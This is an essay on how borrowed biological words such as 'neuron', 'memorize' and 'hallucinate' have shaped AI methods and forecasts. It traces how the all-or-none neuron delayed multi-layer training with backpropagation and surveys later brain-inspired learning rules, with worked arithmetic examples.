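# How borrowed biological metaphors have constrained AI methods and safety thinking

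## What a borrowed word brings with it, and how to tell whether it misled

AI researchers have taken much of their vocabulary from living things. They build neural networks, run evolutionary algorithms, give their models "attention" and say that models "hallucinate". People who worry about dangerous AI write about drives, instincts and abilities that emerge. Most of these words began as metaphors, and many now have technical definitions that have little to do with biology, but readers, and sometimes researchers, still have the everyday meaning in mind. It is an open question whether these names have led researchers to turn down methods that worked, or to expect events that the mathematics gave them no reason to expect.

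Copyright law offers a small example. According to the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023), practitioners commonly write that models "learn", "memorize" or "hallucinate", and such words can lead people to conclude that a machine does these things by the same mechanisms as a person. Researchers define memorization precisely and measure only what fits their definitions. Some readers outside the field use the word more broadly, for instance to include a model's imitation of a style, which researchers study separately from memorization. The broader use comes naturally because a person who knows a painter's work by heart can often describe or imitate its style too.

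Some of these words are not strictly biological. Attention and hallucination come from psychology, and emergence has roots in philosophical debates about whether living things have properties that no account of their chemistry could explain. All three belong with neurons and evolution because they also lead people to base their expectations of a program on what they know about creatures.

### The machinery under the names

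A neural network is a large formula built from many small ones, called units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next.

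Training means finding good weights. The programmer defines a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and the computer then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The last term is the slope of the loss L as the weight w changes, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 2, so an input of 3 gives an output of 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is 9 and the slope is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With η = 0.01, the weight rises to 2.18, the output rises to 6.54, and the error falls to about 6.05. Training a large network repeats this arithmetic many times with billions of weights.

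A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It produces text by predicting one piece, adding it to the end and predicting again. A threat model, a term from computer security, is an explicit account of how an AI system could do harm, including what the system can do, what would lead it to cause harm, and which safeguards would have to fail.

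### Known, ruled out, untested

A metaphor describes a target, such as a program or a training run, in terms of a more familiar source, such as a brain or a species. *Metaphors as models* (Humar, 2021) uses Aristotle's example of calling Achilles a lion. Listeners understand that Achilles is brave and don't expect him to have a mane, because they already know which features of a lion don't apply to him. Scientists who borrow a word for something they have only begun to study don't yet know which features apply, and have to work that out as part of their research.

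Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, described this sorting in the 1960s, using terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. Her standard example, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, compares a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. Balls and molecules both have mass, and such shared features make up the positive analogy. Colour belongs to the negative analogy because molecules have none. The neutral analogy consists of features that nobody yet knows to be shared or not, such as whether molecules scatter off one another with the same effective cross section as balls would. Physicists use the comparison because these open questions can be tested.

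The features of an artificial neuron can be sorted in the same way. It combines many inputs into one output, as a nerve cell does, but it needs no blood supply. Early designers assumed that it also had to fire all-or-nothing like a nerve cell, so they built units that output only 0 or 1. That requirement was a neutral feature, still untested. Much of the trouble with biological language in AI comes from treating untested features like this one as known.

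Hesse also said when an argument from analogy deserves belief. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, lists her conditions:

1. The two things must share observable features.
2. The features must hang together causally within each domain.
3. The target must not lack anything essential to the source.

Her example is someone who wonders whether there are people on the Moon. The Earth and the Moon are both spheres, but roundness does not cause a planet to have inhabitants, and the Moon lacks the atmosphere that human life depends on, so the argument fails even though the likeness is real. The causal condition matters most for AI. Brains and neural networks both consist of many connected units, but brains need blood because they are made of living cells, so the shared structure gives no reason to expect that a network needs it too. An argument that a trained system will share some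 trait of animals therefore has to identify what produces the trait in animals and show that the same cause, or something with the same effect, is present in the training.

Brains and computers are a hard case because people have borrowed words in both directions. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, point out that "computer" first meant a person who did calculations, that popular writers of the 1940s presented the new machines as giant brains, and that neuroscientists now often describe brains as computers. The two may therefore seem alike partly because people describe them with the same words. Baria and Cross quote MacCormac's 1984 warning: "Metaphors can be most dangerous when one forgets they are metaphors."

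### Why a young science may need them

Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, argued that scientists often cannot replace metaphors with literal descriptions at the start of a theory. *Metaphor and theory change* (Boyd, 1993) begins from the philosopher Max Black's account, in which a metaphor invites people to apply a whole system of associated ideas to a new subject and leaves open which of them will hold, rather than standing in for a finished list of similarities. Black concluded from this openness that metaphors lack the precision of scientific statements. Boyd answered that many ordinary theoretical terms are open in the same way.

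Di Filippo and Ponisio (2015), in *Expresiones metafóricas en ciencia*, reconstruct the rest of Boyd's argument roughly as follows. Researchers often suspect that some kind of thing exists before they can define it. They have no word for it, so they borrow one. The borrowed word works as a hypothesis about what the thing is like and opens a line of research. As the work goes on, researchers should be able to spell the metaphor out, add new terms and remove ambiguities. Precision comes late, and it depends on careful method, not on the words first chosen. Boyd concluded that if a family of metaphors goes on proving fruitful, the only plausible explanation is that many of its terms refer to something real.

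Genetics is a case where borrowed words helped. Biologists describe genes as text, with letters, transcription, translation and proofreading, and each of these words now has a definite meaning in the chemistry of the cell. According to Humar, the metaphor made genetics easier to discuss and helped biologists develop new theories of what genes do. Boyd distinguished such theory-building metaphors from those teachers use to explain settled knowledge. The neural network is arguably a theory-building metaphor too, since the biology of neurons gave researchers the idea.

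Supporters of Boyd's defence can overlook that a metaphor, if it is a hypothesis, can be false. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, showed this with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning bodies gave off. Chemists introduced the word because of the effects of something real, oxygen. If a term referred to whatever had prompted it, "phlogiston" would be a name for oxygen, and no scientific term could fail to refer. Cummiskey therefore held that the metaphor behind a term limits what the term can refer to. The term refers if researchers find something roughly like what the metaphor implies, and otherwise it is empty.

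A metaphor's fruitfulness is also weaker evidence that it describes something real than Boyd allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recalls that certain nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks. They searched the separate lines in the light an atom gives off for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. The analogy guided their research for many years, but quantum theory then explained the lines entirely differently. These physicists at least had data that could contradict their analogy. The historian Nancy Stepan described a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers "construct… data that conform to it".

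### The rename test

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked his field's use of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer would like a program to do rather than what it does (Paine, 2009). A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that the program understands, which is the point in dispute. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

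His worked example concerns semantic networks, which were a popular way of storing knowledge in a program: labelled nodes, joined by labelled links. A programmer might write

IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)

and feel that the program now knew something about happiness. McDermott proposed replacing a key name with a gensym, a meaningless label that the programming language Lisp generates automatically:

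IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)

This, he remarked, "looks much more dubious". Yet if the programmer makes the change throughout, the program runs exactly as before. The lost plausibility had come from the English word and from a reader who knows what a state of mind is. In *Truly Part of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, went further and renamed everything. Nobody can tell from G1071(G1072, G1073) whether it concerns happiness or hamburgers, and running the program, however many times, will not restore the meaning.

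The same check works on claims as well as code. For example, a reader can replace "memorized" in "the model memorized the book" with a nonsense word. If researchers gave the model the opening of a chapter and it produced the following page word for word, that result is still true whichever verb describes it. But the word "memorized" was the only reason to think that the model can therefore recall and consider the book as a reader can. That might still be true, but it would need separate evidence.

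The rename test measures how much of a claim's appeal comes from its name, not whether the claim is correct, so a strict user could reject a good idea too early. Charles Darwin took the word "selection" from breeders. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what was known of the struggle for existence, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable", and that he then tested whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. Darwin used the analogy to get the idea a hearing and relied on the facts to support it. That is about all Boyd's defence requires, and McDermott need not object to it. The rename test becomes fair some years into a research programme, when a claim ought to have support beyond its name.

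The test doesn't supply a better vocabulary either, since nobody can write a textbook in gensyms. *Grasping AI* (2023), a set of exercises for designers, observes that "training" a model has a very different feeling from "fitting" it to data. But "fitting" is also a metaphor, taken from tailoring, even if it sounds more sober. Hesse came to hold that all language is metaphorical and that literal meaning is only a limiting case. Even without going that far, we can accept that a researcher who drops one metaphor will usually pick up another, so it is more useful to examine what people inferred from the word.

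### Three questions and two cautions

To find out whether a borrowed word misled the people who used it, one can ask:

1. What did the word add that the mathematics and the data did not?
2. Is there a record of people acting on it?
3. Did results or forecasts improve without it?

Together, the rename test and Hesse's sorting answer the opening question. A borrowed word may add a design requirement ("the unit must fire all-or-nothing"), an expectation ("the system will want to survive") or a reassurance. The argument that machines are harmless because they never evolved a survival instinct relies on biology as much as the argument that any intelligent thing will fight for its life, and both need to pass the rename test.

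Psychologists have found in experiments that changing a metaphor can shift people's judgements, but this doesn't show that a particular word shifted a particular field. Evidence for that would be a paper, design or forecast in which people gave the borrowed idea as a reason. If nobody acted on a suggestive name, objecting to it is a matter of taste.

It is easiest to test whether work goes better without a borrowed word when the word shaped a method, because researchers can drop the requirement it suggested and compare error rates. Forecasts take longer because they can't be checked until their date arrives. For claims about future harm, the nearest substitute is to write out the threat model in plain terms, without the biological word. If the danger is still just as convincing, the argument didn't depend on the word, but any gap that appears was already in the argument.

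Even three clear answers can leave the cause uncertain. Suppose a good method went unused for twenty years while a metaphor gave people a reason to reject it. Over those years computers also became much faster, data sets grew, and funders changed their minds about the field more than once. Any of these changes might explain the delay. The metaphor is to blame only to the extent that people at the time cited it, or that the method would have run on the machines they had.

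A metaphor that misled one group may have inspired another. *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask* (2026) notes, in a discussion of how people interpret metaphors, that the same metaphor can support several coherent readings. The word "neural" might lead one engineer to copy a detail of the nerve cell that turns out not to matter, and encourage another to keep working on networks of simple units through years when most colleagues have given up on them. If we count only cases like the first, every metaphor will seem misleading.

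## The all-or-none neuron and the late arrival of multi-layer training, 1943–1986

Early network designers copied the nerve cell's all-or-none firing, and through the 1960s nearly all artificial neurons were step units, which output only 0 or 1. Gradient descent cannot train several layers of step units. Backpropagation can train several layers, but it needs units whose output changes smoothly, and it became widely known only in 1986. Some of the people involved later attributed part of the delay to beliefs about real neurons, but they did so ten to fifty years after the events, and other explanations fit much of the same record.

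### From nerve impulses to learning machines

The step unit came from Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician who was still in his teens when they met in 1941. McCulloch wanted to explain nervous activity that continues after its cause has gone, such as pain from an amputated limb, and suspected that impulses were travelling around closed loops of cells. In an account published posthumously in 1974, he said he had lacked the mathematics and that Pitts had it. In their 1943 paper, they argued that logic could describe nervous activity because nerve cells fire all or nothing. A firing cell stands for a true statement and a silent cell for a false one.

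Liu's *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (2024) restates the McCulloch-Pitts model in modern terms. Units output 0 or 1, weights and thresholds are whole numbers, and time moves in discrete steps, with each unit's state depending on its inputs one step earlier. McCulloch and Pitts proved that such a network can carry out any operation of true-or-false logic. With an external tape, it can compute anything that a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) can.

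All-or-none firing was a useful assumption for McCulloch and Pitts because their proofs about what a network can compute rest on it. They were not asking how to train a network by small corrections, and they even proved that a network with loops and fixed connections can imitate one whose connections change. They therefore had no reason to care whether a unit's output had a slope.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, did need to adjust the weights in his perceptron. Its sensory units passed signals to association units, which passed signals to response units. Random wiring joined the sensory units to the association units and usually stayed fixed. Training changed only the weights leading to the response units, and only after a wrong answer. According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based on interviews from 1989, Rosenblatt showed that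 if such a perceptron can perform a classification at all, the procedure will find suitable weights after a finite number of corrections.

Rosenblatt meant the perceptron as a theory of the brain. He subtitled *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) "Perceptrons and the theory of brain mechanisms". In slides about Rosenblatt's work, Nagy (2011) quotes a description of the perceptron as "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition".

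At Stanford, the engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian "Ted" Hoff built a rival machine, the ADALINE, and published its learning rule in 1960. It was a single unit that added up its weighted inputs and passed the sum through a quantizer, which turned positive sums into +1 and negative sums into −1. (Using −1 instead of 0 makes no difference to what follows.) In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bernard Widrow* (2013), Widrow described assembling the first one over a weekend with parts from a shop in Palo Alto.

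The weights of that machine were knobs. Thinking about synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, led Widrow and Hoff to a better working component. A synapse is an electrochemical device, so they put pencil leads into a copper-plating solution and set each weight by depositing or stripping copper, which varied a lead's resistance between nine ohms and about a quarter of an ohm. They then joined several ADALINEs into a MADALINE ("many ADALINEs"), with one layer that learned and a second layer of fixed logic.

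### Why a step unit cannot follow a slope

Gradient descent needs a slope to follow. A step unit outputs 1 when its input sum is above 0. If the sum is 0.3, a small change in a weight might move it to 0.29 or 0.31, but the output stays 1. The slope is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged however wrong the output is. The output changes only when the sum crosses 0, where it jumps and has no slope.

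A sigmoid unit replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

For an input sum of 0.3, the output f is 0.574. The slope of this curve is always f × (1 − f), here 0.574 × 0.426 = 0.244, so raising the sum by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.0024. This slope is enough to work out which way to move the weight and by how much.

Widrow and Hoff had a way round the problem for a single unit. They measured the error before the quantizer, as the difference between the desired output d and the raw sum s. The raw sum changes smoothly, so their rule, least mean squares or LMS, is true gradient descent:

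w ← w + 2η(d − s)x

Widrow had earlier moved each weight back and forth, one at a time, to see whether performance improved. LMS computed the corrections for all the weights at once.

*30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) explains that a single unit with two inputs can compute only 14 of the 16 possible logical functions, and that a unit with many inputs can compute only a small fraction of those possible. One of the two missing functions is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A network can compute it with an extra unit between input and output, called a hidden unit, which fires only when both inputs are 1 and then strongly suppresses the output. A designer can set these connections by hand, but a network that has to learn them needs a target for the hidden unit, and the training examples supply targets only for the final output.

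Researchers knew all this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example in a review and wrote that nobody had found general criteria for teaching the intermediate layers. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*, which later received much of the credit for exposing the problem, was published in 1969.

### Backpropagation in steps

Backpropagation gives each hidden unit an error signal calculated from the errors in later layers. The smallest example has one input, one sigmoid hidden unit and one sigmoid output unit. In this example, the input is 1, the first weight is 0.3, the second weight is 0.5 and the desired output is 1. The loss is half the squared error.

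1. Run the network forwards. The hidden unit's sum is 0.3 and its output 0.574. The output unit's sum is 0.5 × 0.574 = 0.287, and its output is 0.571.
2. Find the output unit's error signal. The output is 0.429 too low. Multiplied by the slope of the output unit at that point, 0.245, this gives 0.105.
3. Pass the signal back. The hidden unit's error signal is 0.105 times the connecting weight, 0.5, times the hidden unit's own slope, 0.244, which makes 0.0128. If a hidden unit feeds several others, it receives the sum of their contributions.
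4. Change the weights. Each weight rises by the step size, times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the value that passed along it. With a step size of 1, the second weight rises to 0.560 and the first to 0.313.

On the next run the output is 0.580 instead of 0.571. The general rule for step 3 is

δ(hidden) = f′(s) × Σ w·δ(next layer)

where δ is an error signal, f′(s) is the hidden unit's slope and the sum runs over all the units it feeds. If the hidden unit is a step unit, f′(s) is zero, the whole product is zero, and the first weight never moves. Units with straight-line outputs would have a slope, but they would be no use either, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum and the extra layer would add nothing. The output has to bend without jumping.

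Widrow's laboratory later provided something close to a controlled test. In 1987 Widrow and two colleagues returned to the MADALINE and devised a new rule for training several layers, still with sharp quantizers. The next year David Andes, of the US Naval Weapons Center, replaced the quantizers with sigmoids. The resulting rule involves nudging a unit's input sum slightly and measuring how much the network's final error changes. With quantizers, a small nudge usually leaves the error unchanged. Widrow and his students recognised that, for small nudges, the sigmoid version is mathematically equivalent to backpropagation.

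### Several discoveries

Control engineers were using calculations closely related to backpropagation by the 1950s and 1960s to steer systems whose positions and speeds change smoothly. Yann LeCun, who developed a version of backpropagation for neural networks in 1985, wrote that one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin with it. Seppo Linnainmaa described the same kind of calculation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, for tracking rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed it for layered networks in about 1971, though his 1974 thesis applied it to political forecasting. David Parker rediscovered it in 1982.

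The psychologist David Rumelhart did the same that year. In a 1995 interview printed in Anderson and Rosenfeld's *Talking nets* (1998), he recalled that he first pretended the units were linear, worked out how to train them on that assumption, and then put in sigmoids. Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in 1986, and this time other researchers took it up. Rumelhart told Olazaran that he had not heard of Werbos until well after publication.

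Olazaran warns against reading much into the resemblance to control theory, because it explains nothing about neural networks unless someone carried the idea from one field to the other. The resemblance does show that people who weren't thinking about neurons found the calculation naturally. That may mean that the idea of the neuron hindered its discovery, or only that control engineers were already working on smooth problems.

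### What the participants remembered

In *Talking nets*, about thirty years after the events, Widrow recalled arguing with Rosenblatt over the perceptron's random first layer. Widrow had suggested connecting the pixels directly to the weights that learned. Rosenblatt defended the random layer and "insisted that a perceptron had to be built this way because the human retina" was built that way. Widrow added that he was doing engineering, not trying to model nature.

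If Widrow remembered correctly, biology decided the design here, but it didn't clearly make the design worse. A layer of fixed, random units can happen to include the unit that exclusive-or requires, whereas Widrow's simplification would have left a single trained layer, which can never learn exclusive-or. The dispute was also about how the units were wired, not about their all-or-none step function.

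Widrow told Olazaran in 1989 that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training two layers, and that he stopped working on neural networks largely for that reason. In *Talking nets* he explained that backpropagation could not have worked with his units because their quantizers were sharp, and that nobody he knew of was thinking about smooth ones. He did not say that he had kept the quantizers to imitate the nerve cell, which would be an odd motive for someone who said he was not copying nature. He had written his doctoral thesis on quantization, which is another possible explanation. Details in such interviews also need checking, since he dated Hoff's departure for Intel to 1965 or 1966, but Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel only in 1968.

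The most direct testimony that the all-or-none neuron stood in the way comes from Werbos, who took the method to Minsky in 1970 or 1971. Werbos has told the story at least three times:

- In 1989, about eighteen years later, he told Olazaran that Minsky had called the work unpromising and had said that every neural modeller knew the neuron "follows McCulloch and Pitts". Werbos suspected that Minsky also disliked hearing of a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*.
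- In *Talking nets*, in an interview from 1993, Minsky's worry is about credibility. Neither of them was a biologist, and nobody would believe them if they contradicted the biologists' official model.
- In 2021, fifty years later, in Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos*, the worry has become fear: "the modelers will all kill me, and I have to deal with my reputation".

The appeal to what everyone knew about neurons appears in the two earlier versions and is implicit in the last. The fear for Minsky's reputation appears later and becomes more prominent. Minsky gave his own account to Olazaran in 1989, bringing up the episode without being asked about Werbos. He said that the idea was trivial and converged slowly, often after 100,000 repetitions, that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it, and that such processes usually got stuck. He did not mention neurons. The two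 men agree that Werbos presented the idea and Minsky turned it down, but they disagree about why. Each had an interest in his version, since Werbos was defending a claim to priority and Minsky a judgement that looked poor by 1989.

Hinton told his story soonest after the events, in 1995, roughly ten years later. When Rumelhart first showed him backpropagation in 1982, Hinton's objections were mathematical. If all the weights start out equal, the hidden units receive identical corrections and never differ (random starting weights fix this), and the method might settle on a poor solution. Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on and off at random, with a learning rule so simple and local that he thought it must be how the brain works. After more than a year of disappointing results, he went back to backpropagation and asked his students to program it. They refused,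 saying that real neurons send only bits, so "these real-valued neurons are totally unrealistic". Hinton wrote the program himself in a weekend.

The first test nearly put Hinton off the method again. The network had to pass eight different signals through three hidden units. Three units that can only be on or off would need all eight of their possible patterns to do this, so Hinton looked for those patterns. When he didn't find them, he concluded that the method was not much good. Then he looked at the error, which was zero because the network had solved the task using values between on and off.

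The students gave the biological requirement as their reason for declining a particular piece of work, which is the best evidence that people acted on it. Their refusal is also evidence of a short delay in one laboratory after Rumelhart had the method. The physicist Terrence Sejnowski, who had helped to invent the Boltzmann machine, tried backpropagation soon after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983 and found it about ten times faster.

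### Other reasons for the delay

Fear of local minima justified some distrust of gradient descent, but not a preference for all-or-none neurons. A local minimum is a set of weights that no small change improves, although a much better set exists elsewhere. Widrow and Lehr plotted the error of a two-input ADALINE against its weights, measuring it for the raw sum, after a sigmoid, and after a quantizer, which makes the output all-or-none. Only the error of the raw sum is certain to have a single lowest point. The other two can have several, and the quantizer's error surface was the hardest to descend.

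Minsky's point about slow computers conflicts with what his own co-author said. Papert told Olazaran in the same year that the published experiments were "computationally very tiny" and that anybody could have run them in the 1960s. Papert was belittling backpropagation, which is a reason for caution, but a rough calculation supports his claim. If a small network needs 50 operations per repetition and a computer takes a hundredth of a second over each operation, 100,000 repetitions take about fourteen hours. Widrow's group was simulating networks on an IBM 1620 in the early 1960s, though Widrow remembered it as "very, very slow". Slow machines would have limited backpropagation to toy problems, but they don't explain why nobody demonstrated it on toy problems, which is how Rumelhart and his colleagues made their case in 1986.

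The need for simpler hardware is a better explanation, at least for Stanford. Widrow and Lehr note that a quantizer is easier to build than a sigmoid and much simpler to compute. When all signals are +1 or −1, a unit needs no multiplication because it can add some weights and subtract the others. Widrow cared about this enough to return to quantizers in 1987, when he already knew about backpropagation. But this advantage does not strictly require a quantizer during learning, since Widrow and Lehr point out that one can train with a sigmoid and use the quantizer only for the final answer.

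Researchers were also used to thinking of networks as logic circuits. Hawkins's review discusses "multiple-layer logical circuit arrangements" and measures a network by the share of logical functions it can realise. To people who saw the task that way, an output of 0.574 would have looked like a fault. This habit is hard to separate from the biological explanation, because McCulloch and Pitts had derived the logic from the all-or-none impulse. Digital computers, which also work in zeros and ones, reinforced the habit for reasons unrelated to brains.

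For the years after 1971, the field's standing may matter more than any of these. According to Olazaran, *Perceptrons* had closed the debate about neural networks for most AI researchers, and Werbos was too isolated to reopen it. Some of the resistance Werbos met had nothing to do with neurons. By his account, the Harvard control theorist Larry Ho, whose 1969 textbook with Arthur Bryson contains a similar algorithm, said Werbos's method would not work "in a million years". Others at Harvard later accepted that it would work but told him it was too slight for a doctorate.

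### Brain modellers who gave up the step

Several brain modellers were early to consider smooth units, which suggests that devotion to the brain was not the main obstacle. Rosenblatt's 1962 book includes perceptrons with continuous outputs and a proof that a single layer of them can learn. It also contains a "back-propagating error correction procedure", from which backpropagation gets its name. The procedure uses rules of thumb to pass corrections from the response units back towards the sensory end, and Rosenblatt admitted that he had no quantitative theory of how it would perform. Stephen Grossberg, who modelled biological nervous systems, used sigmoid units well before 1986, and in 1987 he objected that no brain could carry out backpropagation.

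By 1962 all the parts of multi-layer gradient training were in print. Widrow and Hoff had gradient descent for one layer but kept the quantizer. Rosenblatt had hidden layers, errors travelling backwards and even smooth units, but did not use gradients. Combining these parts would have been a fairly small step, and the all-or-none neuron is at most part of the reason nobody took it. Widrow and Lehr say the idea "never occurred" to anyone in the 1960s because of the sharp units themselves, but they don't explain why researchers kept those units.

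Werbos's work is the strongest evidence that biological ideas sometimes helped the field. He reached backpropagation while trying to build a mathematical model of the brain, and he took the idea of a backward flow from Sigmund Freud's theory of psychic energy, which he turned into equations for derivatives. "First, it was Freud, then it was an algorithm, and then it was mathematics," he said in 2021. He also had a physiological answer to Minsky. A single impulse is all-or-none, but the recordings in Werbos's textbook showed cells firing in volleys whose strength varies continuously. A unit that outputs 0.574 can represent a cell firing at a little over half its maximum rate. If Werbos's account of the meeting is right, Minsky was defending a simplification made in 1943 for the sake of logic, while measurements of real nerve cells supported Werbos.

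## The demand that neural networks resemble the brain, from 1986 to 2026

After 1986, critics could no longer deny that multi-layer training worked, but they could still argue that no brain could do it. The best known of these critics was Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA who had later turned to neuroscience. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) wrote that the new algorithms had seemed to promise a fresh approach to how the brain computes, but that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects".

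One of Crick's objections was that backpropagation, taken at face value, needs information to travel rapidly back along each axon, the fibre that carries a nerve cell's output, from the synapses at its far end. Signals do travel that way, but orders of magnitude more slowly than nerve impulses (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016, *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*). Other critics pointed out that a real nerve cell usually either excites or inhibits all the cells it feeds, whereas an artificial unit can excite some and inhibit others.

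These are objections to a theory of the brain. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, published the same year, Hinton (1989) described his field's models as ones that "emphasize computational power rather than biological fidelity", and gave two reasons for studying them. The first is that they resemble the brain more than ordinary computers do, so they may reveal principles that brains share. The second is that they suit parallel hardware. Only researchers with the first reason need to answer Crick. Because the word "neural" covers both aims, it is easy to mistake an objection to the brain theory for an objection to the machine. In a later interview, Crick guessed that brain-like parallel computing would prove "more and more useful, but you can't be sure".

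### Weight transport

Backpropagation uses most weights twice, once on the signal going forward and once on the error signal coming back. A computer reads the same number from memory both times. In a brain, the forward and backward connections would be separate synapses, and the backward one would have to keep matching the strength of the forward one as it changed. Grossberg raised this objection in 1987 and called it the weight transport problem. Two-way connections are more common in the cortex than expected by chance, but according to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* they are not always present, let alone equal in strength.

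Lillicrap and colleagues found that the copy need not be exact, or even close at the start. Leaving out the slopes of the units, the two methods compute the hidden layer's error signals δ from the output errors e as follows:

backpropagation: δ = Wᵀe

feedback alignment: δ = Be

W is the table of forward weights, and Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. B is a table of random numbers that never changes. Learning works as long as the signal from B points, on average, within 90 degrees of the signal backpropagation would send. There is no reason to expect a random B to meet this condition at first, but the forward weights change during training until it does.

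We can see why in a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input and the desired output are both 1. The first weight starts at 0, the second at 0.5, and the fixed feedback weight is −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

1. The output is 0, so the error is 1. Backpropagation would multiply this by 0.5 and raise the first weight. Feedback alignment multiplies it by −0.8 and lowers the first weight.
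2. The hidden unit's output becomes negative, and the network at first gets worse. Its output falls to about −0.17.
3. The second weight changes by the ordinary rule, error times hidden output. The error is positive and the hidden output negative, so this weight falls too, and eventually drops below zero.
4. Two negative weights give a positive output. If the steps are small, the weights settle near −1.40 and −0.72, and the output reaches 1.

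The second weight has taken on the sign of the feedback weight, and from then on the error signals point in the right direction. In larger networks, Lillicrap and colleagues measured the angle between the error signals of feedback alignment and those of backpropagation. It began near 90 degrees and soon shrank, though never to zero. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1% and backpropagation 2.4%, averaged over 20 runs. Earlier attempts to defend backpropagation as a theory of the brain had mostly looked for ways to keep the two sets of weights equal, which turned out to be unnecessary for tasks of this size.

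### From digits to photographs

Handwritten digits are easy enough that many methods do well on them. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, including Hinton and Lillicrap, moved on to ImageNet, more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation, which sends each layer values to aim for instead of an error. They chose network designs that suited target propagation, then searched separately for good settings for each method.

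On ImageNet the networks' first guess was wrong this often:

| Training method | Error |
|---|---|
| Target propagation, best version | 98.34% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.08% |
| Backpropagation, same kind of network | 71.43% |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 63.93% |

Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Even the backpropagation results were poor for 2018, partly because Bartunov and colleagues had given up some standard design features for biological realism. They warned that researchers had spent years tuning image networks to suit backpropagation, so an initial failure did not prove that the alternatives could never work.

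Some methods that avoid weight transport have since come close to backpropagation's accuracy, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026). In 2019 a method called Weight Mirror, which adjusts the backward weights until they resemble the forward ones, reached 23.4% error on ImageNet with a standard 50-layer network, against 22.9% for backpropagation. A 2024 variant of feedback alignment came within half a percentage point of backpropagation on a smaller network. Weight transport is therefore no longer much of an obstacle. But these methods still send errors backwards through the network. Under a strictly local rule, each connection changes using only signals available at that connection. The survey found no such rule that matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a large language model.

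### Hinton's doubts and the forward-forward algorithm

Hinton never quite accepted backpropagation as an account of how the brain learns. In September 2017, when nearly every successful AI system was already trained with it, he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of it and that his view was "throw it all away and start again". In December 2022 he proposed a replacement, the forward-forward algorithm, arguing that there was no convincing evidence that the cortex sends error derivatives backwards or stores its activity for a later backward pass.

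Forward-forward trains each layer separately, without passing errors between layers. The network receives real examples, such as a digit with its correct label, and false ones, such as the same digit with a wrong label. Each layer computes a "goodness", the sum of its squared outputs, and adjusts its weights to push goodness above a threshold for real examples and below it for false ones. Hinton wrote that the method was somewhat slower and less accurate than backpropagation. He suggested it for low-power analogue hardware and as a model of the cortex, not as a better tool for ordinary computers.

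Others have since improved it considerably on images. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, classified 51.58% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but with a network four times wider than the standard one. On the same small network, their method scored 23.04% and backpropagation 46.16%. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports 49.87% on a reduced ImageNet with 200 categories, where earlier work with backpropagation had reached 61.8%.

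Language is harder still. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) trained small language models of increasing size and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 28 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 28 equally likely pieces of text, so lower is better.

| Weights (millions) | Backpropagation | Forward-forward | Each layer predicts the text |
|---|---|---|---|
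| 7 | 138 | 516 | 166 |
| 16 | 68 | 313 | 84 |
| 30 | 48 | 275 | 64 |
| 51 | 39 | 256 | 54 |
| 124 | 28 | 258 | 42 |

The last column shows another local method, which trains every layer to predict the next piece of text. It does far better than forward-forward, but it too falls further behind as the models grow. Forward-forward stopped improving between 51 and 124 million weights. The 124-million model is tiny by 2026 standards, but nothing in the trend suggests that the gap would close in a larger one.

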